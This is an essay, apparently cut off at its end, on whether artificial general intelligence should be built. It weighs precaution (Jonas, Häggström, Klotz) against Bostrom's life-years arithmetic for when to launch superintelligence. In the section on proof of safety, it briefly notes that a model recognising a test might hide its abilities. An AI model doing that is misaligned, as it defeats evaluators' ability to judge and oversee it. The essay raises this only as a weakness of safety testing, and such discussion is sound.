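# Should AGI Be Built? How Ethical Deliberation Bears on Whether, When and What to Build

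## What it means to ask whether AGI should be built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, from writing software to drafting contracts to planning research. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across the same range. A post-AGI future is the condition of society after AGI exists, including who holds power, how people live and what they can still change. Much public argument about AGI concerns how soon it will arrive and what will follow. Whether anyone should build it is a separate question, one of ethics and politics at least as much as computer science.

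By late 2026, the companies trying to build AGI were themselves asking whether it should be built. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported strong progress towards its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but conceded that its reasons for wanting one did not show that it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make their own successors. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also asked for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Constantin (2026) put that statement at the top of her report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people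 AI can get*.

### Can, will and should

People often confuse the claims that humans can build AGI, that they will, and that they should. The first claim is about engineering, and experiments provide direct evidence about it. The second is a forecast that depends on money, rivalry and law as well as engineering. The third is a judgement about what is worth doing, which doesn't follow from experiments or forecasts without a further premise about value.

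Public statements include examples of each. In September 2026 OpenAI published the view that machine intelligence "is starting to exceed that of humans in transformative ways", which is a claim about what machines can do. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, made a forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) when he described humanity's passage into powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Academics make the same forecast. *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, published by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute about a July 2025 meeting it supported, starts from the premise that such a future will no doubt arrive and the only open question is how to prepare.

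Two of these claims sometimes appear in one sentence. In an earlier statement of its principles, OpenAI held that it is not "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI development forever, because the upside is so great. A large upside is a reason to think a permanent halt undesirable, but it affects whether a halt is possible only indirectly, by giving many people a motive to evade it. People who want a halt but think it impossible have a reason to look for ways to make it possible, while those who think a halt would be possible but bad have a reason to oppose it.

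An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, shows how hard it is to keep the claims apart. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed from the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invited essays on three propositions about the timing and impact of AGI. Heather Douglas replied with *On Artificial General Intelligence: Asking the Right Questions*. Two of the propositions asked when AGI would arrive, and she objected that this treats it like an earthquake or an asteroid strike, when AGI will exist only if people choose to make it. The question to ask is therefore why they should, and "because we can" is not an adequate answer. (She also doubted that AGI would serve people better than AI built for specific tasks.)

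One commenter thought the Future Fund was already asking whether AGI should be built. One of the Fund's propositions concerned the chance that, if AGI came by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose much of its potential through losing control of it. If that chance is serious, the commenter wrote, then obviously nobody should build AGI. The probability of catastrophe does bear on whether to build AGI, and may be the most important consideration. But getting from "serious risk" to "do not build" also requires a premise about how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit and to whom, and that premise is not obvious to everyone. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, for example, describe the risks as serious but are still working to build AGI.

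Earlier in the exchange the commenter had asked Douglas whether she meant that we shouldn't build AGI; that we can't, because many of the tasks have no clear standard of success to train a system on; or that we won't, because narrower systems will pay better. Douglas answered that people could try, but she doubted the result would be useful, both because the criteria of success are vague and because a machine has no body or emotions to learn from, as humans do. She therefore thought they shouldn't try. She also hoped the argument would make "we won't" more likely, by casting doubt on the value of AGI and therefore on the incentive to build it.

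So Douglas's "shouldn't" rests on a weakened form of "can't", and her "won't" is something she wants to bring about more than something she predicts. The commenter noticed that this is awkward, because if AGI has no value and nobody has an incentive to build it, there is no need to talk anyone out of it. Douglas could fairly reply that incentives depend on beliefs about value, and those beliefs may be wrong. Forecasts about human choices differ from forecasts about earthquakes because an argument that persuades enough people changes the outcome.

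Her argument about usefulness has held up less well than the rest of her case. When she wrote, the commenter's example of a fairly general system was GPT-3, a text generator from 2020. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the figures cover one kind of work, but they still make it hard to maintain that general systems will turn out to be of no use. They do not affect her claim that usefulness and feasibility do not settle whether AGI should be built.

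### Why "can" does not imply "ought"

The contrast is older than the present companies. In 1967 the System Development Corporation, a software firm, issued a paper by the planner Hasan Ozbekhan called *The Triumph of Technology*, with the subtitle "'can' implies 'ought'". The title describes a civilisation that regards technology as triumphant and treats the feasibility of something as a reason to do it. Later writers call this general attitude the technological imperative, the idea that people ought to build whatever they can, or will build it whatever anyone thinks. In the paper's abstract, Ozbekhan proposed that planners establish their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them. He argued that this would free policy from "expediency" and let people judge it by "relevance".

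The subtitle reverses the principle that "ought" implies "can", which most moral philosophers accept in some form and usually trace to Kant. Under this principle, someone can have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it, so nobody has a duty to be in two cities at once. The principle does not imply that being able to do something creates a duty to do it, so inferring "we ought to" from "we can" confuses the principle with its converse.

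Being able to do something does not create a duty to do it, because any real choice includes the option of holding back. A company that can train a new model in January can also leave it untrained. If ability created duty, the company would have both a duty to train the model and a duty not to.

Few people argue that AGI should be built simply because it can be. They usually rely on an unstated premise, for instance that new knowledge is always worth having, or that a less careful rival will build AGI if we do not. These premises may be true. The one about rivals has considerable force and is central to most arguments that AGI is coming regardless. But each premise needs to be defended, and once it is stated, the argument no longer infers "ought" from "can" alone.

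### Four questions inside "should we"

"Should we build AGI?" is itself several questions, and people who appear to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The broadest question is whether to build AGI at all, ever. Answering it requires comparing the best future that people could reach with AGI against the best they could reach without it. That takes evidence on which benefits require a general system, and on how much of the danger would remain after decades of careful work. It is easy to confuse this question with the question of when to build AGI. Someone could fully agree with OpenAI's statement that society should not stop development forever and still want no AGI for fifty years.

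When to build AGI depends on how quickly the danger is falling. A year's delay is worthwhile if the danger falls by enough in that year to outweigh the benefits people go without. Deciding when to build therefore requires evidence about how fast safety research is moving, whether it moves faster with stronger systems to study, and what people lose by waiting. Amodei (2026) concentrated on this question in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that not building deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast is reckless, so companies should improve their models more slowly.

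What kind of system to build, and for what purpose, is partly a design choice. A developer can aim for an autonomous agent or a tool that waits for instructions, and can limit how capable it becomes. Engineering evidence can inform these choices, but someone also has to say what the system is for. At the July 2025 workshop, Beatrice Erkers of the organisation Existential Hope sketched one future in which countries coordinate to limit agentic AGI and rely on AI tools instead, and another in which technology development is decentralised. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who convened the workshop with colleagues, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". If he is right, developers are choosing designs without an agreed account of the society those designs are meant to serve.

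The final question is who should decide. Answering it requires different evidence, about who bears the risks, whether they have agreed to bear them, and whether they can remove the people who make the choice. The merits of a decision do not settle who had the right to make it, because a company with no mandate can choose better than a legitimate body. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman acknowledging the issue, writing that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He and Brockman did not explain how society would decide. As Constantin pointed out, their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

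A company may have to decide whether to start a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up that reproduces Amodei's announcement, Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its makers intend, and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

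The delay concerns when to build. It may also slightly change what kind of model Anthropic builds, if the alignment work succeeds. It doesn't bear on whether to build such models at all, because a company prepares for a run that it expects to carry out. Anthropic also keeps the authority to decide, since it chose the delay and will judge whether the delay has achieved its purpose. Amodei has separately asked Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. That would shift some of this authority to the state, but the request also presupposes that there will be a next model.

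Even an answer about timing can be narrow, settling whether to train one model under certain conditions while hardly changing how much a company trains overall. In August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattack, OpenAI confined work on it to more secure research environments. OpenAI analysed some of its reinforcement-learning work (training in which a model learns from rewards) and found that the computing power used for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI thinks this suggests that researchers moved some of their work to other models.

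In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the emphasis on "whether" is partly a mistake. He recalls people who spoke of building AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and replies that developers and governments can change the odds, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this assumes what it needs to prove, namely that competent work and moderate caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The objection seems sound as far as it goes. If careful developers could cut the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 10, how they built AI would matter enormously, but 10 per cent might still be far too high. Knowing how to build AI more safely therefore settles whether to build it only if some achievable level of care makes the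 risk worth taking.

### The moral terms

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on whose losses count, and moral philosophers disagree about this. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad because of how it affects people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the good of people whose existence depends on our choice counts too.

Two people who accept the same forecast could give opposite advice about delaying AGI if one holds the impersonal view and the other the person-affecting view. Suppose that a ten-year delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would avoid 80 million deaths on average, which count on both views. On the impersonal view, the generations that extinction would prevent count too. They might outnumber the living many times over, so even a small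 reduction in risk would outweigh very large losses from waiting. On the person-affecting view, those generations are left out, on the ground that someone who never exists has not lost anything. The 80 million deaths avoided are then weighed only against the deaths, during the ten years, of people alive today whom medicine developed with AGI might have saved.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed a tenth of the population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild, though it would be among the worst events in history. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

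The tyranny is also an example of lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become practically impossible to change. Lock-in can also happen more slowly and without a dictator. At the July 2025 workshop, Tianyi Alex Qiu of Peking University presented work on one such route, in which AI-generated text shapes what people write and the two reinforce each other until particular values or practices become entrenched. A permanent ban on AGI would also be a lock-in if it were enforced so well that no later generation could revisit it, so the idea can count against such a ban as well as against building.

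A person may not know which of these moral views is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the facts. An executive who is unsure whether a model's weights are secure can hire people to try to steal them. If she is also unsure whether generations who may never be born have a claim on her, she can't find out by testing the model, and she may have to decide whether to start the training run before she has an answer.

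## The case for not building without proof of safety

People who have to act before a question is settled need a rule for the meantime. A burden of proof is one such rule, and it determines which side must make its case before a project may go ahead, or before anyone may stop it. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas a publisher doesn't have to show that a novel is harmless. The strongest case against building AGI treats it like the medicine. On this view, those who want to build AGI owe everyone else a justification beyond being able to build it, and they should wait until they have one.

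The choice of default matters a great deal when nobody knows much. In 2023, while considering whether to sign an open letter calling for a moratorium, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. He said that the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to everyone's death had too many gaps for him, and that he could as easily imagine one that ended with the world saved. He was asking the people who wanted a halt to fill in the gaps. If the burden of proof falls on the builders, they have to fill in the gaps in the story that ends well.

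### Jonas on staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas did most to give this position a philosophical basis, with his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. According to Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, scholars generally accept that the book laid the foundations of the precautionary principle. This principle, which Jonas never called by that name, holds that people should guard against a grave harm without waiting for full proof that it will happen.

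In his address *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), Jonas argued that recent technology changes the basis of ethics because present actions now reach so far into the future. He proposed an imperative to act compatibly with "the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in Berdinesen's essay *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 2023). The word "genuine" rules out more than extinction, so a future in which people survived as well-kept dependants might also violate the imperative.

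Jonas accepted that almost anything a person does puts someone else's interests at some risk, but he objected to risking everything that others have. A statesman may stake a nation's survival in war if the alternative is its destruction, but not to turn a tolerable life into a splendid one, because people can live without the greatest good and can't live with the greatest evil. Jonas allowed no bet on the survival of humanity as a whole. He held that individuals may perhaps choose to die, but humanity has no right to suicide, and nobody can presume that future people would consent to their own non-existence. A developer who offers cures and abundance in return for some chance of extinction is proposing the kind of bet that Jonas ruled out.

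Jonas held that there is a duty to ensure that human beings exist at all. This differs from the impersonal view because he did not add up the happiness of possible people. An essay in Philosophy World Democracy explains that he wanted a responsibility "independent of any idea of a right", since people who do not exist can neither claim anything nor give anything back. Theis (2019) finds a weakness in this duty, because it rests on metaphysics and will not persuade a reader who doubts that human existence is good in itself. That reader could still object to risking the lives of eight billion living people.

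Jonas also argued that when a hopeful forecast and a dire one both seem credible, people should give more weight to the dire one, a rule he called the heuristics of fear. One of his reasons was that technology takes large steps, unlike evolution, which proceeds by small steps and can absorb its mistakes. Another was that a technology gathers momentum, so people are freest to refuse it at the start. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a line quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. He thought it unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well.

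A rule that gives priority to forecasts of catastrophe is hard to check against experience, since the record can look the same whether a warning worked or was never needed. The rule also needs a limit, because someone can imagine a catastrophe following from nearly any project, and giving every such forecast priority would stop nearly all of them.

### The Faust parameter

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) tries to say how much risk is acceptable. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But if the chance were 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, Häggström wouldn't object, because he thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global disaster. So some risk of catastrophe is tolerable,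 but it is difficult to say how much.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Häggström takes this expected value seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also sets aside the far larger totals that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets by counting future generations. He considers them an unnecessary detour if AI might kill people who are alive now. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can therefore accept his case.

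He calls this threshold a person's Faust parameter, meaning the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for what AI offers. The term comes from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* (2023), a blog post written while Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson defined it more narrowly, as the chance of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and confessed that his own figure "might be as high as 0.02".

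The parameter measures willingness to take a risk and does not estimate the risk, although readers soon confused the two. In Aaronson's follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he gave an estimate as well: about a 2 per cent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". (In a later post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as its authors and said that the least he could do was update.)

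Häggström objects that the risk accumulates. If a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each rival's model too. If every release carries that risk independently, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. That is about 82 per cent after ten releases and 67 per cent after twenty, and it falls below half after 35. To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06 per cent.

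This calculation depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the 2 per cent is the chance that systems of this general kind are deadly, and that if they are, the first release will kill everyone. Then surviving the first release would show that later ones are safe too, and the total risk would stay at 2 per cent however many followed. Real releases probably fall between these cases. Their risks are linked because they share methods, but each release is more capable than the last and may be dangerous in new ways. Häggström is still right that a limit on acceptable risk has to cover the whole programme of development. Aaronson's original figure arguably did, since it was the risk he would accept in a single bargain for all the answers at once.

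By the same arithmetic, having survived past releases is little reassurance about future ones. If each of the last ten had carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a better than four-in-five chance of surviving them all.

### What would count as proof

Nobody can measure the actual risk and compare it with a Faust parameter. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double digits, but when a reader of his blog asked where the figure came from, he replied that the problem is too complicated for an exact calculation. On its own, such an estimate would be a poor basis for telling anyone to stop. Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, who he says should convincingly demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

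Scientists and AI developers have gone ahead without proof of safety. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it almost certainly could not, but added that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. In it, OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and called for more research, but it released the model anyway.

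Companies rely mainly on evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and Häggström thinks these can't meet the burden of proof. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, so testers can't rely on the results unless they already know it is honest. Testers also have to run the model to test it, so they are the first people exposed if it is dangerously good at manipulation.

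More testing would help with the gaps in coverage but not with deception. Engineers can show that a bridge will stand without testing every possible load, because they understand steel well enough to calculate what it will bear. Developers have no comparable theory of large AI models. For now, requiring proof of safety therefore comes close to banning AGI, and supporters of the requirement ought to say so. The ban would not have to be permanent, because research could supply the missing theory.

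### Whether an aligned AGI would be safe

David Klotz, of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, thinks that people would still have reason to hesitate even if the theory arrived and a developer proved that its system would do what its makers intended. Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the danger lies in general intelligence itself.

Klotz starts by questioning the idea that general intelligence is so valuable because it made humans dominant. He argues that humans chose the criteria for dominance, such as technology and control of the environment, and that an intelligent species is bound to do well on them. He prefers to judge species by how long their lineage lasts, a measure that doesn't favour intelligence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion.

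He then looks for signs that intelligence helps a species survive. Birds with larger brains die at lower rates, but larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. When an asteroid strike wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals with varied diets, often burrowing or living in water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped these animals survive.

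Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks general intelligence is the only survival strategy that has produced threats to the species that uses it, and that this is not a coincidence, because the knowledge needed to cure a disease also helps someone to make one. An AGI would have the same ability to help and to harm whatever its goals, so even a well-aligned one would carry the risk. He concludes that the value of general intelligence is an open question and that those who want to build more of it must show that the risks are manageable. He describes this as assigning the burden of proof, not as a prohibition.

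The weak step in the argument is measuring value by persistence. The comparison is uneven because humans are a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of related genera and cyanobacteria are a far larger group still. Our lineage goes back as far as any bacterium's and also survived every mass extinction. Humans are young as a species, but mammal species commonly last only about a million years. Klotz concedes that survivorship bias affects his examples, since the many simple lineages that died out are not here for comparison.

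Persistence also leaves out most of what people care about. Few people would trade a million years of human life for a billion years of bacteria. Klotz partly grants this, but answers that the practical case for AGI, that it will solve pressing problems and improve welfare, is itself a claim about what is valuable for survival. That is mostly wrong, because benefits such as a cure for dementia would be worth having even if they did not help the species survive any longer.

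Klotz's point about double-edged abilities doesn't depend on the fossil evidence. A system that faithfully helps one government design vaccines could also help another design a pathogen, and its alignment with its users would be part of the problem. The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that intelligence can prevent extinctions, by deflecting asteroids or stopping plagues. He answers that humans have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to control them. That answer generalises from one species, and mostly from one century of its history, but it is enough to show that the world could still be unsafe with a system that had been proven aligned.

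### Whether narrower tools would do

People give up less by requiring proof of safety if they can get most of what they want from AGI without building it. Douglas argued in *On Artificial General Intelligence* that they can. Specialised systems were already screening tissue samples for cancer and predicting how proteins fold, and she thought they succeeded partly because each task came with a clear test of success to train against. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argued similarly in his 2024 slides, *Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development*, that if people can clearly specify a task, they can probably train a system to do it, usually better than any human.

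The performance of general systems in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the premise that narrow tools supply most of the benefit. Häggström cites measurements by METR, which tests AI models, showing that the length of tasks language models can complete has grown exponentially. OpenAI's estimates for its research agents are consistent with this. Much of this work has no simple test of success, which hinders training a specialised tool even more than training a general one. A commenter on Douglas's essay said that generality reduces the need for data about each task, and that now looks like the better prediction.

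Aguirre's version of the proposal has held up better because he would give up less. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he asks humanity to close the "gates" to systems that are highly intelligent, general and autonomous all at once, and to build powerful, trustworthy tools instead. A protein-folding program is intelligent without being general or autonomous. A chatbot can be intelligent and general and still wait for instructions, so he could accept much of what general models do. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he denies that closing the gates means giving up AI's potential benefits.

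Limiting the autonomy of research agents would mean giving up some of their benefit, since they are useful largely because they can work for hours without supervision. It is unclear how much of the promised benefit would be lost, because OpenAI's figures don't compare its agents with what specialised tools and human researchers could have achieved for the same money. If the burden of proof lies with the builders, they would have to make that comparison and name the benefits that only an autonomous general system could deliver.

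### Duties to the system itself

Even an AGI that posed no danger to people might be wrong to build if it could itself be wronged. Klotz considers this possibility without claiming to know whether a machine can be conscious. If an AGI were a rational being, then by Kant's principle nobody could rightly treat it merely as a means. Klotz also borrows a comparison with parenthood from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Like parents, the makers of an AGI would create it without its consent and shape its mind, so they would owe it a decent life and would have to ask whether creating it was in its interest.

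Other philosophers he discusses give similar advice for different reasons. Thomas Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness, because such consciousness might multiply suffering on a vast scale. Joanna Bryson thinks people have a duty not to make machines to which they would owe anything, since caring for those machines would take resources from beings who already need them. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, shares the worry that developers may be creating minds in continuous distress, but thinks well-meaning developers should not hold back too much while less scrupulous ones continue.

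Klotz adds that general intelligence might harm the beings who have it, since it tends towards self-destruction. This argument seems too strong, because it would also count against having children. The interests of AGIs could also favour building them, since on the impersonal view, if AGIs would have good lives, those lives are a reason to create them.

Evidence that an AGI is safe for humans would not answer this objection and might make it worse. The obvious ways to keep an AGI safe are to confine it, test it constantly, alter it, and delete it if it misbehaves. These measures would seriously harm a being with interests, so a developer who is unsure whether its system has interests may be unable to protect people without the risk of wronging the system.

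### Whether precaution also forbids waiting

The standard objection to this case is that precaution can be a reason against waiting as well as against building. Aaronson gives the example of nuclear power activists in the 1970s and 1980s, who were sure they were protecting the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. He argues that they increased the use of fossil fuels and contributed to climate change by making reactors slow and expensive to build. The precautionary principle doesn't help here because it doesn't specify which course is the precaution. Someone who fears an engineered plague, for example, could call building AGI a precaution.

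The usual reply is that one mistake is harder to undo than the other. If humanity waits and later finds that AGI would have been safe, it can build it then, though it will have lost the benefits of the intervening years. If it builds AGI that turns out to be unsafe, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. The nuclear example fits this pattern fairly well, since countries that turned away from reactors can still build them, although the carbon dioxide already released will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

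Demanding proof of safety is a good reply to someone who wants AGI for faster growth, but it is weaker where waiting also risks something permanent. People who die during the delay are lost for good, and humanity could destroy itself in some other way before AGI arrives. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and that a safe AGI would remove them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of extinction risk, so it would reduce the overall risk only if those ten years of research lowered the risk from AGI by more than that. Jonas's rule allows for this case, since he let the statesman gamble everything to escape destruction. Anyone using that exception to justify building AGI would have to show that the other dangers are that serious and that AGI would remove them.

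## The case that delay costs lives

Jonas allowed the statesman to risk a whole nation because it faced destruction anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that everyone now alive is in a similar position. Ageing and disease will kill nearly all of us within decades unless medicine changes radically, and he thinks superintelligence could bring about that change. If so, the deaths that occur while the world waits for a safer system count against waiting.

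### The surgery analogy

Bostrom argues that humanity would not be safe if nobody ever built superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, would remain. To the slogan that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, he answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He also objects to the comparison critics of AI companies often make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safe.

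He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery is much more likely to kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many healthy years. She might reasonably postpone it if a better surgeon is on the way, though she could die before the surgeon arrives.

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, nearly 8 per cent of the eight billion now alive. If AGI would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly eight percentage points to save more people now alive than it let die.

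The analogy works only for people who already exist. A patient who refuses surgery dies, but humanity can outlive all its current members by having children. Bostrom acknowledges this limit explicitly, adopting the person-affecting view throughout and leaving the impersonal view for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including the moral status of digital minds, so his calculation leaves out the AGI's own interests.

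### A rule for launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He counts years of life, whereas the sum above was in deaths. Let m₀ be the chance that a person dies in a given year without AGI, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance of death never changes, remaining life expectancy is one divided by that chance, or 1/m₀ years without AGI and 1/m₁ years with it. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

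Never launching then gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. Launching now, with a probability x of killing everyone at once, gives (1 − x)·q₁/m₁. Launching gives more if

(1 − x)·q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀).

In his main case, Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the highest risk of death from the launch worth taking is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

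The threshold is much lower if superintelligence does not stop ageing. If it extends average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, they count as 120, and the threshold rises to 1 − 40/120, or 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is so high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. Even if only half the population received the new medicine and the rest lived out their 40 years, the average would be 720 years and the threshold would still be 94 per cent. Anyone who rejects the figure therefore has to doubt that superintelligence would bring very long lives, or reject the way the rule values them. Even the 33 per cent threshold is far above the 2 per cent that Aaronson thought he might accept. A developer could accept Häggström's estimate that the current risk is well into double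 digits and still find it below that threshold.

Bostrom has replied to one critic that it would be highly misleading to read the rule as showing that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The rule shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy under the stated assumptions. It ignores, for instance, who gets the extra years and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much to them as their fiftieth. That is a fair account of the formula, but the "risky surgery" analogy is also a kind of advice, and readers will remember it better than the qualifications.

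The rule also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A launch could instead leave people living 1,400 miserable years under a permanent tyranny with excellent medicine, which would be worse for them than dying. Bostrom's quality weights are always positive, so the formula cannot represent this outcome.

### How long to wait

A developer can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose launching today would kill everyone with probability P, and research reduces P at an annual rate k. Waiting a little longer makes the eventual launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

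For one person, another year of waiting lowers the risk at launch by about k·P, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁ years of life. The person also gets to live the year itself. Against this, they have a chance m₀ of dying during the year and losing the (1 − P)/m₁ years that a launch would have given them on average. They should stop waiting when the gain equals the loss:

k·P/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

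Multiplying by m₁ gives

k·P = m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Differentiating the expression for expected life-years in Bostrom's appendix gives the same condition. Solving for P gives (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), the risk at which to launch.

With Bostrom's figures of m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, and a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, waiting another year at the start gains about 71 years of expected life and loses 17.5, so it is worthwhile. The gain and loss become equal when the risk has fallen to 19.4 per cent, which takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5, years. (Bostrom's table has 9.4 because he takes 10 per cent as the share of risk removed over a full year, which is a slightly faster decline than the continuous rate used here.) Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900, but the launch still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

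The table below gives the best wait for a starting risk of 50 per cent, from the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait, all years valued equally | Best wait, later years discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | Launch at once | 142 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
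| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 12 months | 12 months |

The longest wait in the middle column comes at a moderate rate of progress. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, nearly all the danger is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, a one-year wait gains about eight years of expected life but loses 17.5, so people alive today do better on average with an immediate launch.

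If safety progress is slow, the calculation favours launching without further delay, even with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, because the alternative is near-certain death for everyone now alive. This result is uncomfortable, since most people would take a failure to make a system safer as a reason not to build it. With no progress at all, the launch threshold returns to the 97 per cent of the now-or-never rule.

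The assumption of a constant death rate also overstates the harm of waiting. A rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, about three times the 62 million implied by Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. Most deaths occur in old age, so fewer of the people alive today would die during a short delay. Using the actual rate, about 0.8 per cent a year, would lengthen the best wait in the worked example from 9.5 years to about 20. That overcorrects, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. The best wait should lie between the two.

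### Discounting and unequal stakes

Bostrom considers people who discount the future, giving less weight to benefits the later they come, apart from any worry that they won't live to see them. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice an ordinary remaining life, instead of 35 times as much, and the now-or-never threshold falls from 97 per cent to 44. A risk that starts at 50 per cent and stays there is above that threshold, so the right-hand column of the table has "never launch" for it.

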